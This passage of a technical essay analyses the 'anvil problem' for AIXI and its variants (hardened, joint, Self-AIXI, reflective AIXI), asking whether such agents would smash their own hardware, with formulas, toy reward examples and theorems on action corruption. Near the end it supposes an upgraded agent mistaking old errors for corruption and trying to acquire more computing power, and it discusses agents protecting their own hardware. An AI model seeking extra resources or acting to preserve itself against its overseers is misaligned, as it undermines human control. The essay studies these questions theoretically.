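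Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration. AIXI learns the value of the actions it takes but generally not of those it doesn't, so its initial biases can last forever. Tor Lattimore's 2013 agent BayesExp adds extra exploration and eventually does well on average in every computable environment, whichever universal machine it uses. To achieve this, it must sometimes take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. This remedy for dogmatism would make an agent more likely to drop an anvil on itself, since it has to try everything. The guarantee doesn't protect the agent's hardware, because an agent can satisfy it by falling into a trap where no action earns much reward and the best policy is easy to find.

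### The replies of AIXI's defenders

Three AIXI researchers commented on drafts of Bensinger's posts, and *The Problem with AIXI* links to their anonymized replies. The first sees no real difference between the end of an agent's observations and a fixed black image with a fixed, low reward. This researcher adds that any learner, human or artificial, may drop an anvil on itself before it has learned that doing so is harmful, and that knowing one's own algorithm is irrelevant. The point about learners is fair, since no agent can know of a danger it can't infer from its prior or its experience. But people can learn from the deaths of others like themselves, and AIXI's fixed bridge rule makes such evidence much weaker for AIXI.

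According to the same researcher, AIXI explores only as much as is strictly rational, which might make it easier to bring up than a teenager. AIXI may therefore never find the best policy in some environments, but the researcher calls this "a blessing" because its trainers can keep it from trying dangerous things. Training by punishment works by raising $p$. Rewards never fall below 0, so the worst outcome AIXI can learn to expect is the loss of all future reward, and the training succeeds only if AIXI comes to consider that loss probable enough.

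The second researcher calls Bensinger's arguments good philosophy but doubts that they show any problem for an AIXI of up to human-level intelligence. An AIXI with a body would observe parts of it and build a useful model. The researcher puts AIXI's initial probability of dying at time $t$ at about $2^{-K(t)}$, but thinks that suitable experience could bring it arbitrarily close to 1, and suggests that someone prove or disprove this. If it is true, experience of the consequences of smashing could bring $p$ close to 1 and leave smashing with almost no appeal. The third researcher worries more that AIXI stops exploring too early, since some environments could seem safe to AIXI and then change, but still expects approximations to perform very well in the real world.

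Wyeth reports that Hutter has always insisted AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head. Hutter's argument is that people historically believed in a soul separate from the body and mostly got along fine, so a dualist agent should too. Critics replied that people also feel pain. People born unable to feel it often injure themselves badly, and some have jumped off roofs to impress their friends. One commenter added that early Christianity had to declare suicide a sin because believers who expected heaven had a reason to die soon after baptism. In the terms used here, heaven is a large $g$, and the threat of punishment for suicide shifts weight from $q$ to $p$.

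Wyeth answered that a designer can give AIXI pain by lowering its reward whenever sensors detect a risk of damage, without first explaining to it what its body is. AIXI also has no built-in belief in heaven, and it values the end of its percepts at zero. Both points are correct, but neither guarantees that $pv$ exceeds $qg$. Hutter's analogy doesn't guarantee this either. It shows that dualists can survive with suitable instincts and upbringing, which is consistent with the anvil argument because, according to that argument, AIXI's definition provides neither. Wyeth grants that AIXI in its usual form might eventually destroy itself, and has proposed changing how it treats its past actions.

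In a reply to Yudkowsky's original comment, Wyeth wrote that they had never seen anyone argue the anvil problem "very rigorously". Wyeth says that nobody can assume AIXI would learn to protect itself, but that this doesn't prove it will destroy itself. An approximation of AIXI could form many accurate beliefs about its hardware. It might even conclude that the machine in front of it is running an approximation of AIXI that pursues the same reward, and defend it as an ally. The agent would then have a reason to protect its hardware without believing that it *is* the hardware. This reason is strong only if the agent expects to earn less reward without the ally, and it may not expect that if it thinks its own actions will still take effect. Wyeth also concedes that it is reasonable to expect defective behaviour from an agent with a false picture of itself.

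Wyeth has since defended AIXI, at first claiming to rebut almost all the common criticisms of it, but later called that claim "a drastic overstatement". Wyeth now holds that many of the criticisms are roughly correct but too informal to show exactly where AIXI fails. They agree that AIXI wrongly places itself outside its environment, but argue that no rival approach to building intelligent machines has solved this problem either. They expect a small modification of AIXI to overcome the problem or at least work around it.

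Wyeth also regards the dogmatic prior as less damaging than it looks. Every prior contains some knowledge or prejudice, and an agent can reasonably decline to explore when exploring seems too risky. People can correct its false beliefs by giving it a suitable history to learn from, instead of relying on it to explore. This works well if the prior predicts hell for *not* smashing. A single recorded step on which the agent left its hardware alone and received a reward would completely refute that prediction, because the hypothesis behind it gave that percept a probability of zero. A false prediction of reward for smashing is harder to correct, because the most direct refutation would require the agent to receive another percept after smashing its hardware.

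## What can AIXI believe about losing control of its own actions?

Premise 3 of the anvil argument combines two assumptions, that AIXI itself will select every later action by maximizing and that every action it selects will reach the environment. The first assumption is built into AIXI's planning formula, and no evidence can remove it. But AIXI can learn whether its actions have any effect, just as it can learn any other fact about its environment.

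### What the planning formula fixes

Without discounting, and with a final step $m$, the value of AIXI's best plan after a history $h$ has the form that Wyeth and Hutter give it:

$$\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\xi(e_{t:m}\mid h\,a_{t:m})\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m).$$

Evidence can change any of AIXI's probabilities, but it can't make AIXI replace the maximum over actions with a weighted average. AIXI would need that average to plan for the chance that it will choose badly. A commenter under Nate Soares's post *Failures of an embodied AIXI* made the same point.

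In the same thread, Cyan applied this to a program that simulates the agent's own body. Even after a laser cutter has sliced the simulated computer in half, the program still sets the voltage on the computer's output wire according to AIXI's latest action. Cyan had long argued that a faithful enough simulation would teach AIXI the facts about its body, but conceded that this was the barrier the critics had meant.

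A program can also ignore AIXI's actions, for instance because the simulated motor has burned out and the voltage on the wire makes no difference. Such programs can affect AIXI's choices. Suppose AIXI controls a robot that earns a reward of 0.5 per step at its job. A shortcut through water would earn it 0.6 at this step, but with probability $x$ it would ruin the motor, and the robot would earn nothing afterwards. With discount weights of $2^{-t}$, staying dry is worth 0.5 and the shortcut is worth $0.3 + 0.25(1-x)$, so AIXI stays dry if $x$ is more than 0.2. Once the motor has failed, all actions have the same value under this hypothesis, so it no longer affects which one AIXI chooses.

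In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia says it should be fairly easy to show AIXI that its actions are useless when its motor is dead. Rob B doubts that learning this would make AIXI protect itself, because AIXI might expect to influence the world by some other route after losing its body.

The commenter V_V described programs that ignore all of AIXI's actions after a certain point and let a subroutine called AGENT control the robot. If AIXI gives such a program enough weight, it has a reason not to damage AGENT, since a damaged AGENT would earn less reward. This is the closest AIXI can come to believing that something else will choose in its place. It still plans its later actions to maximize reward, but expects them to have no effect.

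Another commenter, AlexMennen, doubted that AIXI would give these programs much weight. AGENT must be computable, so it can only approximate AIXI, and each program needs extra code to specify AGENT and when it takes over. Such a program is also useful only if AIXI gives it substantial weight before the handover, when no observation yet favours it over a program with no handover. Bensinger raised the same difficulty about programs that halt, and how much weight AIXI gives the program again depends on the number of extra bits needed to specify the handover.

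### A robot that cannot rewrite itself

Soares tests AIXItl, Hutter's computable variant, in a game set in Botworld, a simulated grid of robots that can inspect one another's programs. A robot called Rob carries cargo worth \$1, and another called Omega carries cargo worth \$100. Omega will trade, but only if the first eight registers of Rob's machine contain a simple program that is certain to drop Rob's cargo. A short program written for this game wins the \$100. AIXItl never wins it, however often it plays, because it controls only what goes into the output register of Rob's machine and can't rearrange the other registers.

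The result is correct, but it doesn't show that AIXItl has a false belief about its actions. AIXItl fails because it lacks the necessary action, and it could correctly learn that nothing it can do will persuade Omega to trade. One commenter blamed the wiring between AIXItl and the robot, and added that a person would fail a similar test, since nobody can rewrite their own brain by force of will.

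Connecting AIXItl's output to its program registers would supply the missing action and make premise 3 false. AIXItl would plan as if maximizing will select its next action, when the newly written program will select it. AlexMennen expected such an agent to replace itself very quickly with something useless, because it would start without a good model of self-modification.

Another commenter proposed a way to make the assumption true again. AIXItl writes its programs in a language in which every program halts. The robot keeps a backup of AIXItl, runs each program, and then reloads the backup, so AIXItl always gets to choose again. The commenter admitted that AIXItl still wouldn't understand that it might die, and that something in the environment could interfere with the backup.

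### Actions that AIXI did not choose

What AIXI can learn from a fault depends on whether the fault occurs before or after the machine records the action. One of the anonymous researchers who replied to Bensinger imagined an environment in which, after step 718, one action starts to have the effect of another. AIXI commands its left arm to move, sees the right arm move instead, and learns about the swap. The record holds the action AIXI selected, so the fault is part of the environment. The researcher adds that AIXI can learn any computable change to the actions in this way.

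A fault can also change the action before the machine records it. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, credits Samuel Alexander with the example of a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. Wyeth says that AIXI, naively applied, would never learn to avoid those rooms. It plans its decisions rather than predicting them, so it would keep going back, each time planning to behave properly.

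Strictly, AIXI's definition doesn't determine what it would do in this situation. The definition picks a policy with the highest value from the first step onwards, and this value depends only on histories that the policy can produce. Suppose AIXI's policy begins with action A. A history that begins with action C then has probability zero under that policy, so the policy could prescribe anything after it without changing its value. Wyeth and Hutter note in their paper on embeddedness that the planning formula need not constrain the agent after such histories, which are called *off-policy*. Off-policy histories don't arise if the hardware works, but a stray bit or an electrode can produce one.

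Wyeth and Hutter disagreed for some time about whether electrodes could teach AIXI that its thinking is physical. According to Wyeth, they eventually found they were using slightly different definitions of what AIXI does off-policy.

The natural extension is to apply the planning formula after every history, as the recursive version does. AIXI then takes the recorded actions as given, updates on the percepts that followed, and acts as well as it can from there. Wyeth compares this to watching a friend play a video game badly and then taking over the controller. The friend's mistakes are not evidence about the rules of the game. Likewise, if an electrode forces AIXI to act badly, AIXI treats the action as somebody's poor choice and learns nothing from it about the electrode.

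This follows from the rule that actions are never evidence. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) makes the same rule central to a different universal agent, which updates its beliefs only on the world's responses to its actions. The rule suits an agent that chooses freely, because its decision to press a button is not evidence about what the button does. But when an electrode forces the press, the press is an effect of something in the environment, and an agent that ignores it loses information about its own hardware.

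### An agent that recomputes its past

Wyeth and Hutter devised an alternative that ignores the record of its actions and works out what it would have done. Wyeth now calls it *hardened AIXI*, after the practice of hardening electronics against radiation. Let $\pi$ be AIXI's policy, with a fixed rule for breaking ties so that it always gives a single action. From the percepts alone, the agent computes

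$$a^*_1=\pi(\text{empty history}),\qquad a^*_2=\pi(a^*_1e_1),\qquad a^*_3=\pi(a^*_1e_1a^*_2e_2),$$

and so on. At step $t$ it selects $a^*_t$, whatever the record says it did before. If nothing has interfered with its actions, the recomputed history matches the recorded one and hardened AIXI behaves exactly like AIXI. By step $t$ the recomputation takes roughly $t$ times as long, but approximating the agent is no harder in principle, because the guesses about each past action eventually settle.

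To see what the change achieves, suppose an agent has three actions. Carrying out A gives a reward of 1, B gives 0.6, and C gives 0. Engineers install an electrode that intervenes half the time when the agent selects A, changing the selection to C before the machine records it. Suppose plain AIXI, which uses the natural extension, and hardened AIXI both select A four times, and the electrode intervenes at steps 2 and 3.

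| Step | Selected | Carried out | Reward | Plain AIXI learns from | Hardened AIXI learns from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 1 | A, then 1 | A, then 1 |
| 2 | A | C | 0 | C, then 0 | A, then 0 |
| 3 | A | C | 0 | C, then 0 | A, then 0 |
| 4 | A | A | 1 | A, then 1 | A, then 1 |

Each agent's rewards can be used to compare two hypotheses. On the "reliable" hypothesis, every action always gives its usual reward. On the "electrode" hypothesis, A gives 1 half the time and 0 half the time, while B and C are unaffected. Plain AIXI's rewards have a probability of 1 on the reliable hypothesis and 1/4 on the electrode hypothesis, where each A had only a 1/2 chance of giving 1. The evidence therefore favours the reliable hypothesis by four to one. For hardened AIXI, the reward of 0 at step 2 rules out the reliable hypothesis, but the electrode hypothesis remains possible and gives the four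 rewards a probability of 1/16.

Plain AIXI is right about what happens when the machine carries out A, but it wrongly assumes that selecting A is the same as carrying it out. Nothing in its record can correct this mistake, because the recorded actions always match their effects. It will keep selecting A and earn 0.5 per step on average. Hardened AIXI will switch to B and earn 0.6 once it has learned that selecting A yields only about 0.5.

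The difference would be larger if the electrode always swapped A and C. Plain AIXI would then select A forever, carry out C every time, and earn nothing, while hardened AIXI could learn to select C and earn 1 per step.

### The theorem about corrupted actions

Wyeth proves a general result that covers this example. Let $a_i$ be the action the agent selects at step $i$ and $a'_i$ the action the machine carries out. An *action corruption* $f$ specifies the probability of $a'_i$ given $a_i$, the actions already carried out, and the percepts so far. The notation $f\circ\pi$ means a policy $\pi$ whose selections pass through $f$.

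One can also describe the interference as part of the environment. If $\mu$ is the original environment, the extended environment is

$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t}f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i}\,a_i,\,e_{<i}).$$

The environment $\mu_f$ takes the selected actions as input, lets $f$ alter them, and passes the altered actions to $\mu$. In Wyeth's comparison, a friend in another room sometimes hacks into a player's game and changes the button presses, and the player experiences this as part of the game. If $f$ is computable, $\mu_f$ belongs to AIXI's class of environments, and its program contains little more than the code for $\mu$ and $f$.

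The theorem states that hardened AIXI, acting in $\mu$ with its actions corrupted by $f$, has the same probability of receiving any sequence of percepts as plain AIXI has in $\mu_f$ with no corruption. Rewards are part of the percepts, so the two agents also have the same value:

$$V^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{hard}}}_{\mu}=V^{\,\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}_{\mu_f}.$$

The proof takes any sequence of percepts $e_{1:t}$ and calculates its probability for the corrupted agent:

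1. Hardened AIXI selects $a^*_1,\dots,a^*_t$, which depend only on the percepts.
2. The corruption turns these selections into a particular string $a'_{1:t}$ with probability $\prod_i f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i}\,a^*_i,\,e_{<i})$, given the percepts along the way.
3. Multiplying by $\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})$ gives the probability of these carried-out actions and percepts together.
4. Summing over all strings $a'_{1:t}$ gives $\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a^*_{1:t})$, by the definition of $\mu_f$.
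5. In $\mu_f$, AIXI selects exactly $a^*_{1:t}$ when it receives these percepts, so this is also its probability of receiving them.

In the electrode example, the rewards 1, 0, 0, 1 can arise only if the machine carries out A, C, C, A. This has probability 1/16, the same as the probability that $\mu_f$ gives those rewards after four selections of A.

Step 1 fails for plain AIXI because its later selections depend on the recorded actions as well as the percepts. It may select different actions after the same percepts if the carried-out actions differ, so the sum no longer reduces to $\mu_f$ with a single string of selections.

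Hardened AIXI ignores its actual actions, but a camera can supply the missing information. If the percepts include an image from which it can work out what its body did, it knows both the action it selected and the action carried out, and can learn when they differ. Wyeth suspects that people are in much the same position. We see our hands move and hear ourselves speak, and we may reconstruct our decisions afterwards instead of remembering them. Wyeth calls this argument far from rigorous.

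Wyeth concludes that hardened AIXI deals with computable action corruption optimally, which is true only in the sense that AIXI itself is optimal, relative to its own prior. A version of the theorem holds for any deterministic policy, so an agent's faults carry over to the corrupted setting along with its strengths. If a bad choice of universal machine makes AIXI avoid trying B in $\mu_f$, hardened AIXI will avoid trying it too.

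### From harmless tampering to the anvil

The theorem doesn't mention anvils, but Wyeth connects it to them with an informal argument. Before letting the agent use powerful motors, engineers give it data about the outside world and tamper with its computer in ways that do no lasting damage. The tampering obeys the laws of physics, so the agent gives more weight to extended environments in which $f$ follows from the physics of its own hardware. Such an $f$ takes few extra bits to describe once a program contains the physics. It also implies that crushing the computer would permanently interfere with the agent's actions, perhaps with zero reward forever, so the agent will strongly prefer to avoid the anvil.

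The evidence could build up quickly. Suppose the electrode intervenes exactly when a lamp on the engineers' desk is lit, and the lamp is lit half the time. A hypothesis that includes the wiring predicts with certainty whether the electrode will intervene, while one that treats the interventions as random gives each outcome a probability of 1/2. After 20 trials, the odds have moved by a factor of about a million in favour of the wiring hypothesis.

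A commenter under Bensinger's dialogue had proposed a similar experiment years earlier. AIXI might notice a computer, called BRAIN, whose outputs always match its own, and make a trivial change to BRAIN to test whether BRAIN's outputs are what affect the world. Bensinger replied that AIXI would still regard BRAIN as just a tool. The commenter answered that if AIXI expected to lose its influence on its percepts by destroying BRAIN, it would have enough reason to be careful. But plain AIXI couldn't learn this from the experiment if its record contained BRAIN's actual outputs, since the record would match BRAIN's behaviour even after the change. Hardened AIXI could, because it would compare BRAIN's outputs with the actions it had computed for itself.

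Tampering can't directly test what happens when the computer is destroyed. Two versions of $f$ might agree about every electrode but disagree about what follows the anvil, with one predicting a permanent loss of control and the other perfect control. No harmless experiment changes the odds between them. Rob B compares AIXI to people who think that partial brain damage impairs the mind but total damage frees it. Wyeth's argument relies on Ockham's razor to make the version that predicts perfect control unlikely, since it needs an exception to the physics that explains the electrodes. That is plausible, but the size of the penalty for this exception depends on the universal machine.

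The argument also concerns only the agent's control over its actions, so an agent with the correct $f$ still needs a hypothesis about the rewards that arrive once it can no longer act. In the earlier toy case, losing control makes smashing unattractive because under hypothesis A the agent gets reward only for doing its job. If the reward didn't depend on the agent's work, losing control would not reduce it.

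Another worry is that the agent might learn so much physics that it concludes its choices never matter, since physics determines what the machine does whether or not anyone interferes. Wyeth expects instead that the agent "believes it has free will exactly when it has free will". Because AIXI is uncomputable, no program in its class can predict all its actions exactly from the physics of its hardware. A program that takes the selected action as given predicts them perfectly whenever the machine is working. If a physics-only program gives the correct movement a probability of 90 per cent at each step, 100 steps of normal operation reduce its odds relative to that program by a factor of about 38,000. During tampering, programs that include the interference have the advantage.

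All of this assumes that the hardware runs a very good approximation of AIXI. After an upgrade, a weaker approximation may recompute its past actions differently, because it now finds better actions than the ones it took. It might then mistake its old errors for corruption, conclude that more computing power reduces corruption, and try to get more. Wyeth has not been able to prove that this would happen, because the approximations may be unstable as they converge. In reply to a commenter, Wyeth also agreed that an agent may find it harder to foresee the effects of an increase in its intelligence than of a decrease.

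The engineers must also keep the agent away from anvils until it has learned from the tampering. Without any tampering, it might never learn that it depends on its hardware. Hardened AIXI discovers this dependence through disturbances to its own performance, and Wyeth suspects that it can't do so merely by observing that computers exist. Wyeth is not certain of this, and can't think of an example where it would be a defect in practice. A possible example is an agent that has watched anvils crush a hundred other computers but has never had an electrode in its own. A person in that position would expect the same to happen to them. Hardened AIXI might not, because it would have seen no difference between the actions it selected and the actions its body carried out.

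## Does it help if the agent predicts its own actions or can model a reasoner as powerful as itself?

Hardened AIXI recomputes its past actions, but when it plans, it still assumes it will choose well at every later step. Some other agents predict their own later actions, and some have hypotheses rich enough to contain a reasoner as powerful as the agent itself. Researchers have proved a lot about what these agents can learn and compute, but almost nothing about what they would do with an anvil, so that has to be inferred from their definitions.

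### AIXItl is too slow to simulate itself

AIXItl, the computable variant from *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, considers only programs that are at most $l$ bits long and take at most $t$ computation steps per choice. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will earn. AIXItl accepts a program only after finding a proof that the program never overestimates its value, as AIXI's mixture would calculate it. Each time AIXItl acts, it takes the proposed action with the highest estimate.

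There are roughly $2^l$ such programs, so each choice takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. If $l$ is 50 and $t$ is a million, AIXItl needs about $10^{21}$ steps per choice, while each of its programs has only a million. None of them can predict AIXItl's next action by simulating it. Raising $t$ doesn't help, because AIXItl's own running time rises by the same factor. Only its running time excludes AIXItl from the class of programs it considers. Its code is short, because it contains little more than the search procedure and the numbers $t$ and $l$.

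An agent's inability to model a reasoner as powerful as itself doesn't cause the anvil problem. People can't simulate their own brains, but they know that a falling anvil would kill them, and a short program can model a computer as a box that stops working when crushed. But AIXItl evaluates its programs by AIXI's standard, so it satisfies every premise that AIXI does.

### Joint AIXI predicts actions and percepts together

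In their paper on embeddedness, Wyeth and Hutter study what they call the most direct way to turn AIXI into an embedded agent. Their *joint AIXI* treats the whole history, actions included, as the output of a single program. A joint hypothesis $\nu$ gives a probability $\nu(a \mid h)$ to the next action as well as a probability $\nu(e \mid ha)$ to the percept that follows it. If $w_\nu(h)$ is the weight of $\nu$ after history $h$, the agent predicts the next percept with

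$$\xi(e \mid ha) = \frac{\sum_\nu w_\nu(h)\,\nu(a \mid h)\,\nu(e \mid ha)}{\sum_\nu w_\nu(h)\,\nu(a \mid h)}.$$

It then puts these predictions into AIXI's usual planning formula.

Joint AIXI drops premise 1, since its hypotheses predict actions as well as percepts. A hypothesis gains weight by predicting the agent's actions correctly, so those actions also count as evidence. If an electrode sometimes changes the agent's action, a hypothesis that includes the wiring gains weight by predicting the change, which it would not do in AIXI's mixture.

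Learning to predict actions as well as percepts can make an agent worse at predicting percepts. In the copying environment, each percept repeats the action before it. AIXI's mixture contains a hypothesis that predicts this perfectly whatever the actions are, so the probability AIXI gives to the whole sequence of percepts never falls below that hypothesis's starting weight. Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI has no such lower bound. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability it gives to the correct percept is infinitely often below one by at least a fixed amount, so the probability it gives to the whole sequence of percepts tends to zero. No program can generate these actions, so Wyeth and Hutter describe them as the choices of an adversary.

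Normalisation removes the failure. If the environment is deterministic and never stops producing percepts, the probability that the normalised version assigns to the correct percept tends to one, whatever the agent does.

Together, the two theorems imply that the shortfall is semimeasure loss. Normalisation preserves the ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong percepts, so the wrong percept must become negligible without normalisation too. If we interpret this loss as a chance of death, an adversary can repeatedly make joint AIXI expect to die in an environment that never ends. Martin and colleagues' theorem about safe environments rules this out for AIXI. Normalisation fixes the problem, but it also makes premise 2 true again.

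Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether any of this would happen in practice, since joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce an adversarial sequence. They considered the worst case because joint AIXI's policy is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so the theory gives no useful guarantee about the actions. The positive result covers only deterministic environments, and they think it is unlikely to extend to random ones. In a post about the paper, Wyeth says the work began with a failure to find any solid proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent.

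### Why planning discards a missing action

A joint hypothesis can represent the agent receiving a percept and then taking no further action, which AIXI's hypotheses cannot. When the probabilities a joint hypothesis assigns to the next action sum to less than one, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* interprets the missing probability as the chance that the agent fails to act and ceases to exist.

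Joint AIXI's planning formula does not use this possibility. In the formula for $\xi(e \mid ha)$, the factor $\nu(a \mid h)$ multiplies the weight of each hypothesis $\nu$. If $\nu$ predicts that no action will follow, this factor is zero for every $a$, so $\nu$ drops out of both the numerator and the denominator, and the other hypotheses share all the weight. The formula calculates what will happen *given that* the agent acts, which implies that the agent has survived.

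Suppose a robot earns 0.5 per step, with discount weights of $2^{-t}$. If it drops an anvil on its computer, one last percept arrives with a reward of 0.5. Two joint hypotheses agree about everything up to that point:

- "Broken", with weight 0.99, predicts that the robot takes no further action.
- "Intact", with weight 0.01, predicts that the robot carries on working and earns 0.6 per step.

The mixture gives a 99 per cent probability that the robot will never act again if it smashes its hardware. But when joint AIXI plans the step after the anvil, it assumes that the robot takes some action, which rules out "broken". Smashing is then worth $\tfrac12 \cdot 0.5 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.6 = 0.55$, compared with 0.5 for working, so the agent smashes its hardware.

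The result would be different if "broken" predicted that the last percept never arrived. The loss would then come after the smashing action rather than after a percept, so it would count as zero reward, and smashing would be worth only 0.0055. Joint AIXI's caution can therefore depend on whether the missing symbol is an action or a percept, even though the robot is dead in both cases.

So premise 3 still holds when joint AIXI plans. The agent may predict that it will act badly or not at all, but its planning formula replaces that prediction with the best available action.

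### Self-AIXI expects to act as it usually does

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), remove the maximum from every step except the present one. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has one mixture $\xi$ over environments and another, $\zeta$, over policies. It predicts its later actions with $\zeta$ and chooses its present action by

$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a\, Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a),$$

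where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and then acting as $\zeta$ predicts. The motive was to replace AIXI's exhaustive search with learning. Each time the agent improves on its predicted behaviour, $\zeta$ learns from the new action. In tests, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

The important change here is that Self-AIXI can expect to make mistakes. For example, the robot that cleans up a nuclear site receives a reward of 0.5 per step outside a radioactive room. Inside, it receives 0.8 for cleaning properly and nothing for a misfire. Entering the room takes one step, with a reward of 0.5, and the robot then stays there. On past visits, half of its recorded actions in the room were misfires.

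AIXI plans to clean properly at every step, so it values entering at $\tfrac12 \cdot 0.5 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.8 = 0.65$ and goes in. Once Self-AIXI has learned the rate of misfires, it expects 0.4 per step in the room, so it values entering at 0.45 and stays outside. This is an inference from the definition, since Catt and colleagues don't discuss damaged hardware.

Self-AIXI thus no longer assumes that its own maximizing will select every later action, which is half of premise 3. It still assumes that the action it selects now will be carried out. If an electrode changes half of its A's to C's wherever the agent is, Self-AIXI will keep selecting A, because A looks best at the present step and the choice doesn't affect later interference.

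A self-predicting agent could also account for the possibility that it will stop acting, if its policies were allowed to be semimeasures, whose action probabilities can sum to less than one. Its value formula multiplies the value of each later action by the action's probability and never rescales the total, so any probability of taking no action adds nothing. In the anvil example, smashing would then be worth $\tfrac12 \cdot 0.5 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.01 \cdot 0.6 = 0.253$, and the robot would keep working. But Catt and colleagues define a policy as a full probability distribution over actions, so their agent always acts. A policy could still predict useless or random actions after the anvil.

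Keeping two separate mixtures also limits what Self-AIXI can learn. Environments gain weight by predicting percepts, and policies gain weight by predicting the agent's actions. If the agent watches an anvil crush a twin, it may learn a lot about anvils, but this doesn't change the relative weights of a policy that stops after such a blow and one that carries on. Wyeth and Hutter note that joint AIXI is more general in this respect, because Self-AIXI treats the agent and its environment as independent.

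Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's. Their proof requires the policy class to contain Self-AIXI's own policy, and a further condition on how the agent behaves after histories it doesn't normally produce. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) note that nobody has shown this further condition to hold for any choice of policies and environments.

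Even with the gap closed, the theorem would give little reason to expect Self-AIXI to avoid anvils. It compares Self-AIXI with AIXI using AIXI's own beliefs, so if AIXI overvalues smashing its own hardware, Self-AIXI may come to do so too. It also assumes that the recorded actions come from the agent's policy, which excludes cases where radiation or electrodes alter them. An agent whose hardware has always worked will learn to expect good choices from itself, and its plans will come to resemble AIXI's.

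Wyeth and colleagues also correct one of the original formulas, which doesn't update $\zeta$ on the action under consideration. Suppose Self-AIXI gives a weight of 0.9 to a careful policy that never smashes the hardware, and 0.1 to a reckless one that sometimes does and acts at random afterwards. Under the uncorrected formula, the agent expects that after smashing its hardware it would most probably act like the careful policy. With the correction, smashing rules out the careful policy, so the agent expects to act at random afterwards, which makes smashing look worse if random actions earn less reward.

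### How a reflective oracle avoids contradiction

AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them can contain an exact copy of it. In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) consider this a fundamental flaw, because real environments contain equally powerful systems. A halting oracle, which reports whether a program will ever stop, doesn't solve the problem because it works only for ordinary programs, not for programs that use a halting oracle themselves.

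The proposed solution is a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. Each query specifies a machine $T$, an input $x$ and a probability $p$. The machine can toss coins, and it either prints 0, prints 1 or runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 if $T$ prints 1 with probability greater than $p$, and 0 if $T$ prints 0 with probability greater than $1-p$. In every other case it may answer at random.

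The obvious problem case is a machine that queries the oracle on whether the machine itself is more likely than not to print 1, then prints the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability $q$, the machine prints 1 with probability $1-q$.

- If $q$ is less than 1/2, the machine prints 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 1, which makes $q$ equal to 1.
- If $q$ is greater than 1/2, the machine prints 0 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 0, which makes $q$ equal to 0.
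- If $q$ is exactly 1/2, the machine prints 1 exactly half the time, and the rules allow a random answer.

Only the third case is consistent, so the oracle answers this query by tossing a fair coin.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, define a class of environments computable with a reflective oracle. They prove that the class contains its own Bayesian mixture and that the oracle can compute optimal policies. An environment in the class can therefore contain other agents exactly as powerful as the agent learning about it. Leike and colleagues also prove that some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a program can approximate the agent ever more closely. Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent approach to embeddedness, mainly for this reason.

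The result removes one obstacle to V_V's AGENT programs, which could include only an approximation of AIXI. A reflective hypothesis can include an exact copy of the agent and predict both what the agent will do while its computer is intact and what happens to the robot's reward when the computer breaks.

But the agent still uses the same planning formula. Its hypotheses take actions as given and predict percepts, and it maximises over every later action, so premises 1, 3 and 4 still hold. An agent can model a reasoner as powerful as itself without identifying itself with that reasoner.

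### What happens to silence

Premise 2 is also true for reflective AIXI, although it is false for AIXI. Leike and colleagues include a hypothesis in their class only after the oracle has completed it, turning it from a semimeasure into a proper measure. Suppose a machine prints 1 with probability 0.5, prints 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise prints nothing. The oracle must answer 1 for any $p$ below 0.5 and 0 for any $p$ above 0.7. A binary search for the point where the answers change will end between 0.5 and 0.7. The completed hypothesis uses that point as the probability of 1 and assigns the remaining probability to 0.

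Completion leaves no probability missing, so semimeasure loss can't represent death. An absorbing zero-reward state still can, because the class contains every computable measure and completion doesn't change them. A reflective AIXI can expect zero reward forever after the anvil falls, but it can't expect its percepts to stop.

Completion keeps the weight of silent programs and supplies percepts for them, whereas normalisation removes that weight. In the earlier example, half of the agent's weight was on silence after smashing, a quarter on endless rewards of 0 and a quarter on endless rewards of 1, and working gave a reward of 0.4 per step.

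| Treatment of the silent half | Value of smashing | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it silent | 0.25 | work |
| Normalise | 0.50 | smash |
| Complete it with rewards of 0 | 0.25 | work |
| Complete it with rewards of 1 | 0.75 | smash |

Many reflective oracles exist. Wyeth and colleagues observe that if a machine never consults the oracle and prints nothing, a suitable oracle can complete its output in any way. Whether the agent is willing to smash itself may therefore depend on which oracle it uses as well as on the universal machine.

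No limit-computable reflective oracle can replace silence with zeros for every ordinary program, though a designer might want one that does. Consider a machine that runs a given program and prints 1 if the program halts. If the oracle always completed silence with 0, we could tell from its answer about this machine whether the program halts. Leike and colleagues show that a limit-computable reflective oracle can't be used to tell this for every program, because a machine could then compute the oracle's answer about itself and do the opposite. The version of reflective AIXI that a program can approximate must therefore complete some silent programs in another way.

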